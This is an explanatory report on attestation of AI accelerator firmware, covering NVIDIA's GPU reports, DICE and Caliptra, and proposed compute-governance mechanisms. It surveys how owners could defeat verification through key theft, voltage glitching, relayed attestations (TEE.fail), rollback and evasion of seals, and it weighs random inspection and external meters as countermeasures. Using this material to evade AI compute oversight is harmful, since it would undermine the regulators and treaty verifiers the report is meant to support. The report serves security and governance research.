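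The verifier can run on the customer's virtual machine or in NVIDIA's cloud. The cloud service returns its result as a signed token with an expiry time. The customer's software checks the token and can apply further rules, such as rejecting a driver version that passed every check but is too old. Nertney adds that the service stores each GPU's nonces for 24 hours and rejects repeats. However, each server instance keeps its own list in memory, so the customer should still check that the token contains the right nonce.

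This format is easier to interpret than a TPM quote because the GPU reports each measurement separately, so the verifier can see which one failed without an event log.

A GPU with genuine firmware can still fail attestation. A technician can permanently disable a faulty memory channel in one of these GPUs by burning fuses, and the GPU continues to work normally. The repair changes the hardware measurements, though, and NVIDIA warns that drivers older than 550.127.05 do not recognise the new values. The GPU in the example has an older driver, so it would fail attestation after such a repair. An organisation that checks thousands of GPUs needs a way to investigate a mismatch before treating it as evidence of an attack.

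For a single Blackwell GPU, NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure and verdict format. NVIDIA also uses SPDM in its networking products. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several network adapters and the NVLink 6 switch, which connects GPUs. A verifier could therefore check some of the firmware outside the GPU too.

### What the report covers

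According to NVIDIA, the measurements cover the GPU's firmware and video BIOS, as well as its fixed hardware configuration, its state after start-up, some settings that can change while it runs, and small programs that the driver loads into it. The verdict also includes the GPU's identity and model, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. An optional field lists the GPU's connections to NVIDIA's switches.

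No field describes the customer's workload. A GPU training a large language model and one simulating the weather can return the same measurements. The main processor's quote adds some information because it covers the software in the virtual machine at launch. If that software is a fixed program that accepts only certain jobs, a verifier can infer a good deal from the two statements together about what the GPU can be doing. If the software is an ordinary operating system, the customer can run anything on it after launch.

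NVIDIA's attestation report does not give the GPU's location either. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes this gap and proposes a different method, which identifies a particular GPU by small differences in its memory timing and links it to a place on the network. The method needs neither special hardware nor a key from the manufacturer, but it therefore offers no signed proof of firmware. It could supplement NVIDIA's report but not replace it.

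### Attestation outside confidential-computing mode

NVIDIA's attestation software once required a GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine, according to an earlier version of the company's instructions. The current instructions also list "general GPU attestation" for supported GPUs without confidential computing. This matters for any scheme to check accelerators across a whole data centre, since many operators will not want to run every job in a confidential virtual machine.

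An attestation report gives weaker assurance about what happens afterwards if the GPU is not in confidential-computing mode. In ordinary mode, the server's administrator can read and change many of the GPU's control registers, as well as the data in its memory. Confidential-computing mode restricts this access with a firewall. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million register addresses in each mode. In ordinary mode, 7.94 per cent returned a non-zero value, compared with about 0.02 per cent (1,042 addresses) in confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA has not published what those remaining registers do, and the researchers want it to explain why they must stay accessible.

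Even in confidential-computing mode, passing attestation does not automatically make the GPU ready for use. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the user, or the software managing the machine, must mark the GPU as ready after considering the result. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. The looser arrangement is enough for customers who want to protect their own data, because they have no reason to ignore a failed check. A regulator would need some other way to make an unwilling owner act on the result.

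### NVIDIA's role in the verdict

NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its identity key, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. It also runs the default verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. Customers who use Intel's verification service for the main processor still depend on NVIDIA's service, because Intel uses it to check the GPU.

A government or a cloud customer could run its own verifier instead of sending each report to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's attestation software is open source and includes a local verifier, and anyone can query the reference values, as the IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* explains. A verifier can also work offline, but it may then miss a recent revocation.

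A match between the GPU's firmware hashes and the reference values means that the GPU runs a version NVIDIA released. It does not show whether that version contains a flaw or a hidden function. Most of the firmware's source code is secret, and a rival government might not trust an American company to say what the firmware contains.

NVIDIA also collects users' IP addresses through the cloud service, along with the unique identity of each GPU. An IP address can suggest where a request came from, though the user can route the request through another country.

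AMD publishes less detail about its accelerators. An AMD brochure lists secure boot and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" for the Instinct MI350 series. This supports the claim that AMD's current accelerators have attestation, but it is weak evidence of how well the attestation works.

### DICE and Caliptra

DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a Trusted Computing Group standard for giving a chip keys that depend on its firmware. Buhren and Krachenfels recommended a similar method for AMD's future server processors. The chip begins with a secret *S*₀ that only its first, unchangeable code can read. This code hashes the next program and combines the hash with the secret:

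$$S_1 = F(S_0, H(\text{next program}))$$

*F* is a function that is impractical to reverse. The first code passes *S*₁ to the next program and blocks access to *S*₀ until the chip resets. The next program can derive its signing key from *S*₁, then repeat the procedure for the program it loads next.

An altered program receives a different *S*₁ and never has access to *S*₀, so it cannot derive the approved program's key. An attacker can still sign reports with the altered program's key, but that key's certificate records the altered program's hash, so a verifier can reject the reports. NVIDIA's firmware-dependent attestation key follows the same principle.

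DICE specifies a procedure, but each manufacturer still writes its own code and designs its own circuits to carry it out. Caliptra is an attempt to share that work openly. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA established the project in 2022, and Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* describes the result as a reusable block for processors, GPUs and accelerators. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the project publishes the specification, circuit design and firmware. Anyone can use or contribute to them, but a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

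Outsiders can look for mistakes in a published design, which they cannot do with NVIDIA's current firmware. They still need evidence that a particular chip contains that design unaltered. Caliptra works only when the device starts or updates. The manufacturer can also keep the rest of the accelerator's firmware secret, so an open root of trust could reliably measure a program that nobody outside the company has read.

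Caliptra's design is further along than its documented use in accelerators. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 of the circuit design on 15 October 2025, and it lists a talk on verifying version 2.2 at an industry summit in October 2026. Microsoft reports "broad adoption" since version 1.0. CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, meaning that the companies plan to include it in those product lines. Such plans are weaker evidence than a shipping accelerator whose reports a customer can check. NVIDIA helped found the project, but that does not show that its current GPUs contain Caliptra.

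### Mali GPUs and unchecked firmware

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small computers but are not data-centre accelerators, lack these checks. Hasan (2025) explains in *FAARM* that the operating system's driver loads firmware into a small controller inside the GPU, and that the controller does not check the firmware's signature. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore replace the firmware.

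An earlier attack called MOLE exploited this. The GPU's protected memory was meant to be inaccessible even to a hostile operating system, but the controller could read it, so the malicious firmware could too. The firmware copied data out at more than 40 megabytes a second and could change the results of an AI model. The H100 also receives firmware from the driver, but it checks NVIDIA's signature before running the firmware.

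Hasan proposes moving the check to the processor's most privileged software. That software would verify the firmware's signature and version number, then lock the firmware's memory before letting the GPU start, so that an attacker can't replace the firmware between the check and its first use. Hasan reports that verification takes 1.34 milliseconds and that the system blocked every attack he tried. But the test was a software emulation on Google Colab, so it shows that the procedure works as a program, not that a real Mali GPU can enforce the lock. Hasan also assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the device.

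### What governance proposals need from firmware

Several researchers want to use accelerators to check whether AI developers follow laws or international agreements. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe four mechanisms, based on a workshop held in August 2024. They point out that manufacturers might be able to build some of them from existing features, such as secure boot, through updates to firmware or drivers. If the mechanism is in the firmware, an owner who can replace the firmware can defeat it:

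| Mechanism | What it would do | What altered firmware could do |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable training and inference | Report facts about a workload, such as the amount of computation | Report a false amount |
| Verifiable cluster configuration | Show, and possibly limit, how many accelerators work together | Hide or allow extra connections |
| Location verification | Show where a chip is | Answer on behalf of a chip elsewhere |
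| Offline licensing | Let a chip work only with a valid licence | Skip the licence check |

All four firmware versions need proof that the accelerator is running approved firmware. That proof is useful only if the approved firmware contains the mechanism. The claims in NVIDIA's verdict do not include a count of computation, a location or a licence.

Location verification also depends on keeping the chip's key secret. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a fresh nonce and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. But if the owner can copy the chip's key to a computer near the server, that computer can answer while the chip is on another continent. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using location checks to support US export controls on AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced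 in the US Congress in May 2025, would require such checks on exported chips.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a more general system called flexHEG. A "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and checks that it follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from physical tampering. The requirements include access to data about the workload, accurate timekeeping, and a way to update the rules only with the approval of the agreed parties. Outsiders must also be able to confirm that the system works as described and has no back door, which closed firmware makes difficult.

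The quickest option is to add the rules to the accelerator's existing firmware. For example, new firmware could require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, who would grant it only after seeing evidence that the owner had followed the rules. This option depends entirely on secure boot and on proof that the accelerator is running the new firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that secure boot does not fully resist physical attacks, and that auditors may find it hard to verify firmware on a proprietary chip.

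Dedicated hardware would reduce this dependence but take longer. The report estimates that 3.7 to 7.9 years would pass between a manufacturer starting work on an integrated version and older accelerators dropping out of frontier AI development. Even if a manufacturer had started when the report appeared in April 2025, older accelerators would not drop out until about 2029 at the earliest. The report's goal is to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, so it also considers firmware and parts that owners could add to existing machines.

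One add-on would replace the accelerator's network adapter, so that the guarantee processor could inspect data as it entered or left. In this design, called an interlock, the verifier needs proof of the guarantee processor's firmware but does not need to trust the accelerator's internal firmware. Another add-on could read the accelerator's memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which protects customers from the server's owner, currently blocks such access. NVIDIA would have to make an exception for the monitor.

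Both groups consider physical protection unfinished. O'Gara and colleagues call for further research into resisting tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including governments. Petrie and Aarne argue that the protection needed depends on what the owner promises. An enclosure that reveals tampering may be enough to verify past behaviour, provided nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. A promise about future use needs stronger protection, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could open the enclosure. The enclosure would then have to disable the accelerator permanently before the owner could extract its keys or bypass the rules. The first project in Petrie and Aarne's research plan is to develop a tamper-evident enclosure.

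## What the TPM attacks imply for attesting accelerators

BitLocker protects a laptop's owner from a thief, who has one machine, may not know its PIN, and gains nothing if the disk stays locked. A regulator who asks for proof that an accelerator runs approved firmware may have to guard against the accelerator's owner, who can keep the chip on a workbench for a year, knows every password, and can buy spare chips to practise on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $30,000 for an H100, so an owner who ruined ten of them while learning to read out a key would lose $300,000. That is a small sum compared with the cost of the largest AI data centres, which O'Gara and colleagues put in the billions.

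The owner could refuse to attest, but Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can then presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. To cheat unnoticed, the owner has to produce false evidence that passes every check.

Chip makers did not design for this adversary. According to a RAND report cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the H100's security features suit clouds shared by many customers and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Many of the security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed also said this problem differs from the ones they usually consider. In the worst case, the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user work together against the verifier.

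Ansari sorts adversaries by their resources. A company that wants to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly attack firmware and software. A well-funded group in a permissive country could also use voltage and side-channel attacks on selected chips. A state could edit circuits in a laboratory or plant a back door in a whole production run. The TPM results suggest that companies could do more than Ansari assumes. The equipment used for the voltage attack and the electrical reset was cheap enough for any firm with a data centre, though such a firm may lack the expertise, or staff who would keep the secret.

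### Start-up code and replayed measurements

On PCs, the "tick" rewrote the first code to run, and the voltage attack made AMD's unchangeable code accept a false key. The H100's first program is in read-only memory, so an owner cannot rewrite it. But that program still has to check whether NVIDIA signed the next one, and a well-timed voltage drop might change the result.

NVIDIA lists "fault injection countermeasures" among the features it added to its GPUs in the two generations before the H100. There appears to be no published independent test of them. The published attacks on NVIDIA hardware concern other products or other kinds of fault:

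- Researchers used voltage drops to get around the start-up checks of an NVIDIA chip in Tesla's Autopilot computer and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system, and extracted decryption keys from it.
- An independent researcher, plutooo, in *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, claims to have obtained root keys from a security processor in NVIDIA's Tegra chips, which are not data-centre accelerators.
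- *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, finds that fault attacks on GPUs often misuse the voltage and frequency settings that software can reach, whereas attacks on main processors often involve physical equipment.
- *GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, to gain extra privileges on a GPU.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a voltage attack on the start-up check of a data-centre GPU or extracted its attestation key. This is only mildly reassuring. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a hardware laboratory that does 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are much easier to study. NVIDIA's firmware is mostly closed, and in 2025 the company had no programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*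 (2025) fills gaps in the public information with "well-reasoned speculations". Having to reconstruct the design before testing it slows down both attackers and the researchers who would report flaws.

The reset attack on discrete TPMs transfers less well to accelerators. It relies on the TPM receiving measurements from outside, whereas an H100 measures its own firmware and signs the result inside the same chip.

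A server contains several devices that can restart separately. Suppose a verifier checks a GPU in the morning, and at noon the owner restarts it with older firmware while the main processor keeps running. The morning's report still has a valid signature. A customer's virtual machine should detect the restart, because it ends the encrypted session with the GPU, but an owner who controls the virtual machine can ignore the lost session. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check that approved firmware stays in place, including requests sent at random times with a short deadline for the reply, a counter in the chip that records firmware changes, and electricity meters that show whether the chip ran without interruption.

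### Copies of the signing key

TPM-Fail, ROCA and the voltage attacks on AMD's processors all exposed private keys or the means to calculate them. Moving the root of trust onto the accelerator's die removes the exposed bus but does not prevent key recovery. Intel's firmware TPM had no exposed bus either, and TPM-Fail recovered its keys in minutes.

An accelerator's owner could time signatures as precisely as the administrator did in the TPM-Fail experiments. Whether the timings would reveal anything about the signing key depends on NVIDIA's signing code. Moghimi and colleagues, and later Svenda and colleagues, measured dozens of TPM versions, but no comparable study of accelerators seems to exist. Such a study would be fairly cheap, because the researchers would not have to open the accelerators.

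The damage from a theft depends on which secret the owner obtains. If only the attestation key leaked, NVIDIA could fix the measured firmware, which would also give the GPU a new attestation key, and verifiers could reject the old version. A leak of the fused identity key is more serious because nobody can change that key. An owner with a copy could create an attestation key on any computer and certify it as belonging to that GPU. DICE depends on its starting secret *S*₀ in the same way. Anyone who learns *S*₀ can use it with the hash of any approved program to calculate that program's keys, much as Buhren and Krachenfels calculated AMD server keys for firmware that did not yet exist.

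Certification is weak evidence that an accelerator avoids this risk. According to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the H100 has passed FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic modules, at the second of its four levels. The STMicroelectronics TPM that leaked its keys had passed the previous version of the standard at the same level. (Baker and colleagues cite TPM-Fail as a failure of a highly certified Intel TPM, but the certified product was STMicroelectronics'.) *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that FIPS 140-3 does not explicitly include state attackers in its scope.

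Some proposed uses of accelerator hardware avoid secret keys. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a chip which only checks licences needs the issuer's public key, so an owner who opened it would find no secret. An attacker might still make the chip skip the check; the comparison that failed on AMD's processors also involved only a public key.

The same proposal therefore spreads many separate checks across the chip. Suppose each attempt takes three seconds and has one chance in 500 of defeating a single check. The attacker then needs about 25 minutes on average to defeat one check. Defeating two at once would take about nine days if they failed independently, and three would take about 12 years. But one voltage drop can reach many parts of a chip at once, so the checks may fail together, and adding more could lengthen the attack by much less. Ansari also doubts that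 about 40,000 transistors, the planned size of each check, is enough to include glitch detectors and protection against side channels.

### Borrowed reports and TEE.fail

A genuine report can come from the wrong machine, as in the relay attacks on TPMs, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in October 2025) demonstrates this on accelerators. The researchers used equipment that cost under $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's main processor and its memory. The processor encrypts this memory, but the same data always produces the same encrypted pattern, so they could recognise which values it read while signing. From one signature they recovered a key that Intel certifies, on a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status. They could then sign false statements that a program was running in a protected virtual machine. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation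 from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran jobs without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They did not need to extract a key from the GPU, whose report was genuine. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the borrowed attestation worked because NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine.

The GPU's evidence depends on the main processor's. The researchers told SecurityWeek that confidential virtual machines are the "trust anchor" for NVIDIA's confidential computing, which is why an attack on the processor also defeats the GPU's attestation. Even if the GPU's own root of trust is sound, a verifier cannot learn from a GPU report alone what a particular accelerator in a particular building is doing.

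Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks out of scope for their products. Intel (2025) said that the work did not change its position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company to guard its building and worries only about hostile software, but it leaves a regulator who doubts the cloud company with no protection.

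Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues brought it below $1,000 by using second-hand parts. A policy that relies on an attack being too expensive needs a new cost estimate every few years, preferably from people who have tried to carry out the attack cheaply.

### Approved firmware with known flaws

An accurate report from the right machine may still describe vulnerable firmware. Thieves could use old Windows boot managers to get into patched PCs because Microsoft's signature on them remained valid. Accelerators share this weakness, since NVIDIA will have signed faulty versions before discovering the faults. NVIDIA lists firmware revocation among its GPUs' features, and even without it a verifier can reject old versions because the report identifies them. As with the boot managers, blocking old versions also locks out honest owners who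 have not yet updated.

Attacks on running firmware are harder to detect because a report that mainly covers start-up may not change if an owner later takes control through a bug. NVIDIA also measures run-time settings, but these measurements are not continuous monitoring. *GPUBreach* shows that gaining privileges on a running GPU is a practical concern.

A verifier who does not trust the chip's maker also has reason to doubt the reference values, because the maker supplies them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier and the owner could start a compliant system together, in an environment that hides the owner's secrets, and record the measurements themselves. This would show which values to expect from the agreed firmware, but someone would still have to examine the firmware for hidden functions.

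Rollback would matter more for future accelerators than for present ones. Ansari describes a proposed chip that holds a usage allowance, which falls with each authorised computation and has to survive a power cut. If the accelerator kept the allowance in a separate flash chip, as firmware TPMs keep their state, an owner could copy the flash chip's contents while the allowance was full, use up the allowance, and restore the copy. A protected counter should prevent this, but Werling and colleagues defeated such counters on PCs. A design for metering computation should therefore specify where the chip stores the allowance.

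### What a genuine report is still worth

Attestation is still useful despite these attacks. Most firmware problems in a large data centre don't involve a hostile owner. A technician forgets an update, leaves debugging on, or installs the wrong driver, and attestation lets the operator find the affected GPUs among thousands without visiting them. It also helps against an intruder who breaks in over the network and tries to replace firmware, because that intruder cannot attach equipment to a memory bus. An attacker's work is much easier without these checks, as on the Mali GPUs that Hasan studied, which run whatever firmware the operating system gives them.

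Attestation also makes it harder for an owner to cheat. An owner who might otherwise alter a fleet with one software command has to find a flaw in the chip or open servers. Opening servers takes technicians, equipment and time, and each person involved is a possible whistleblower. Ansari argues that imperfect protection is still useful if cheating costs a company more than complying and if a state's tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later.

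Published attacks have also improved some products. STMicroelectronics corrected its TPM within months, and Intel replaced its faulty code. Baker and colleagues cite a similar change in iPhones, whose start-up protection was often broken in the early and mid-2010s. Publicly known methods now work only on iPhones that have not been updated for several years. A verifier who reads reports from other layers of a system gets only indirect signs of what a chip is doing, whereas firmware on the chip can see the code and data themselves. On-chip evidence would therefore be the most precise available if its security problems were solved.

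A false report signed with a stolen attestation key passes every check, however careful the verifier is. A verifier could receive perfect reports for ten years from a chip whose key was on the owner's laptop the whole time. Installing every update doesn't rule out key theft, since the machine in the TEE.fail experiment had every update Intel offered.

Fixes help less when the attacker owns the chip than when the attacker has stolen it. Patching a firmware flaw does not reveal who exploited it earlier, and nobody can replace a secret stored in the fuses of a chip already in use. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. They conclude that current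 and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be secure enough for this purpose, though they allow that existing features might be adequate.

Whether attestation alone is enough depends on what the owner stands to gain by defeating it. It may be enough for a company checking its own fleet, but a treaty between rivals that relied on it alone would depend heavily on a secret whose loss nobody can observe.

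### Seals, identities and certificates

The obvious way to strengthen attestation is to add evidence that an attacker cannot forge with a copied key. Bus sniffing, the electrical reset, the voltage attacks, rollback and TEE.fail all require access to the hardware inside the case. A tamper-evident enclosure would help against all of them, even if the verifier did not know which flaw the owner planned to exploit. It would not reveal a timing attack, which an attacker can carry out without opening the enclosure.

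A simple switch on the lid is not enough, because people have learned to disable such switches. Servers also break, so the verifier needs a record of legitimate repairs to compare with the broken seals. Baker and colleagues propose routinely inspecting a random sample of enclosures, possibly with tamper-evident cameras. *AI Security Priorities* gives estimates of 18 months to four years for leading firms to develop hardware that resists state attackers. Early versions of a system like the one Petrie and Aarne propose may therefore have to rely on seals and inspections.

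Rejecting duplicate identities is much easier. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 GPUs and has stolen the key of one. A single computer with that key can answer all 10,000 requests unless the verifier requires 10,000 different identities, in which case the owner needs 10,000 keys. The same rule would stop an owner from using one approved GPU to produce the reports for a whole building, provided that the verifier challenges the GPUs at about the same time.

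The cost to the owner depends on the easiest attack. Ansari considers it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, which seems right for laboratory work. Voltage attacks can be quicker. If an accelerator took 41 minutes to break, like AMD's Zen 3 server processor, ten workbenches running day and night could get through 10,000 chips in about four weeks, not counting the time to remove and reinstall them. An owner could also alter each chip's firmware and use its stolen key only to answer for that chip, so the verifier would see no duplicates.

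Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen attestation key stays useful. If a certificate lasts a week, a stolen key becomes useless within a week unless the owner can steal the next one too. On an unpatched Intel TPM, the next theft would have taken four minutes, so expiry dates help mainly after the flaw has been fixed. They don't help against an owner who has the fused key and can sign new certificates. An outside authority could do better by renewing a chip's certificate only if an inspector had recently seen the chip.

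Cloud companies have begun to add a statement about who controls the hardware. Intel says that platform owners can identify the machines they control by the machines' certificates. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting checks on a machine's location, or lists of processors in buildings known to be secure. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) and *TEE Anchor* (2026) propose supplementing the chip's signature with evidence about the data centre or with an organisation's endorsement. Such a statement is a good answer to TEE.fail for a customer who trusts a large cloud company more than an unknown server owner. It helps a regulator only if someone other than the owner makes it.

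### Measurements from outside the chip

Other evidence does not involve the accelerator's keys at all. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of check that a verifier could combine:

- Meters record the electricity that the accelerators use, and the verifier compares it with what the declared jobs should need.
- Network taps record a sample of the data that passes between chips, which should fit the declared job.
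- A separate cluster that both sides have secured reruns random parts of a declared training job to see whether the results match.

An owner with a stolen key can sign a false firmware report, but this does not change how much power the accelerator uses. Meters are also easier to trust than an accelerator because they can be simple, both sides can examine the design, and a verifier can replace a faulty meter without replacing a $30,000 GPU. They still need their own protection, since dedicated security hardware also has a poor record.

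These methods are imprecise. Ansari found no published figure for how often power monitoring misclassifies other heavy computing as AI training. Software that classifies jobs from power, network and chip data has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but with customers who were not trying to fool it. Network taps reveal little if the owner encrypts the traffic and keeps the key. Tight margins might require a sensor for every GPU, which would mean millions of sensors. These methods could therefore expose a large undeclared training run but miss one that used a few per cent of the fleet. They also would not by themselves show which firmware version a GPU was running.

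### How many chips to inspect

An inspector can also pick chips at random and examine them. If a fraction *p* of a large fleet is altered and the inspector checks *n* chips, the probability of finding at least one altered chip is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

because each check has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on an unaltered chip. With 1 per cent of the fleet altered, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. With 0.01 per cent altered, the same 300 checks give only about 3 per cent.

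| Share of fleet altered | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks are as informative for a million GPUs as for 100,000, which makes random inspection practical. But the inspector has to choose which chips to check, from all the chips the owner has. The formula no longer applies if the owner keeps the altered chips in an undeclared building or has a day's notice to move them.

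The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises an altered chip. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, the 95 per cent falls to about 78 per cent. For some attacks, they might recognise none. For instance, nothing in the published work suggests that the voltage attack on AMD's processors leaves a mark on the chip. If it doesn't, an inspector would have to rely on a broken seal on the case.

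Baker and colleagues describe a more thorough examination, in which a laboratory removes a chip's layers one at a time and scans each with an electron microscope to check that the circuits match the agreed design. This destroys the chip, so examining 300 H100s would cost $9 million in chips alone. Scanning only the security circuits would save time. This method would be a good way to find a back door built into the chips, but it would not show that a key had leaked through a timing flaw.

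Random inspection therefore works best against widespread alteration, which an owner would need in order to misuse thousands of accelerators. It is nearly useless for finding one stolen key. If an owner has extracted the key from a single GPU in a fleet of 100,000, an inspector who checks 300 has a 0.3 per cent chance of even picking that GPU. The verifier has to refuse to accept the same identity twice, so that one key is not enough and the owner must tamper with enough chips for an inspector to find one.
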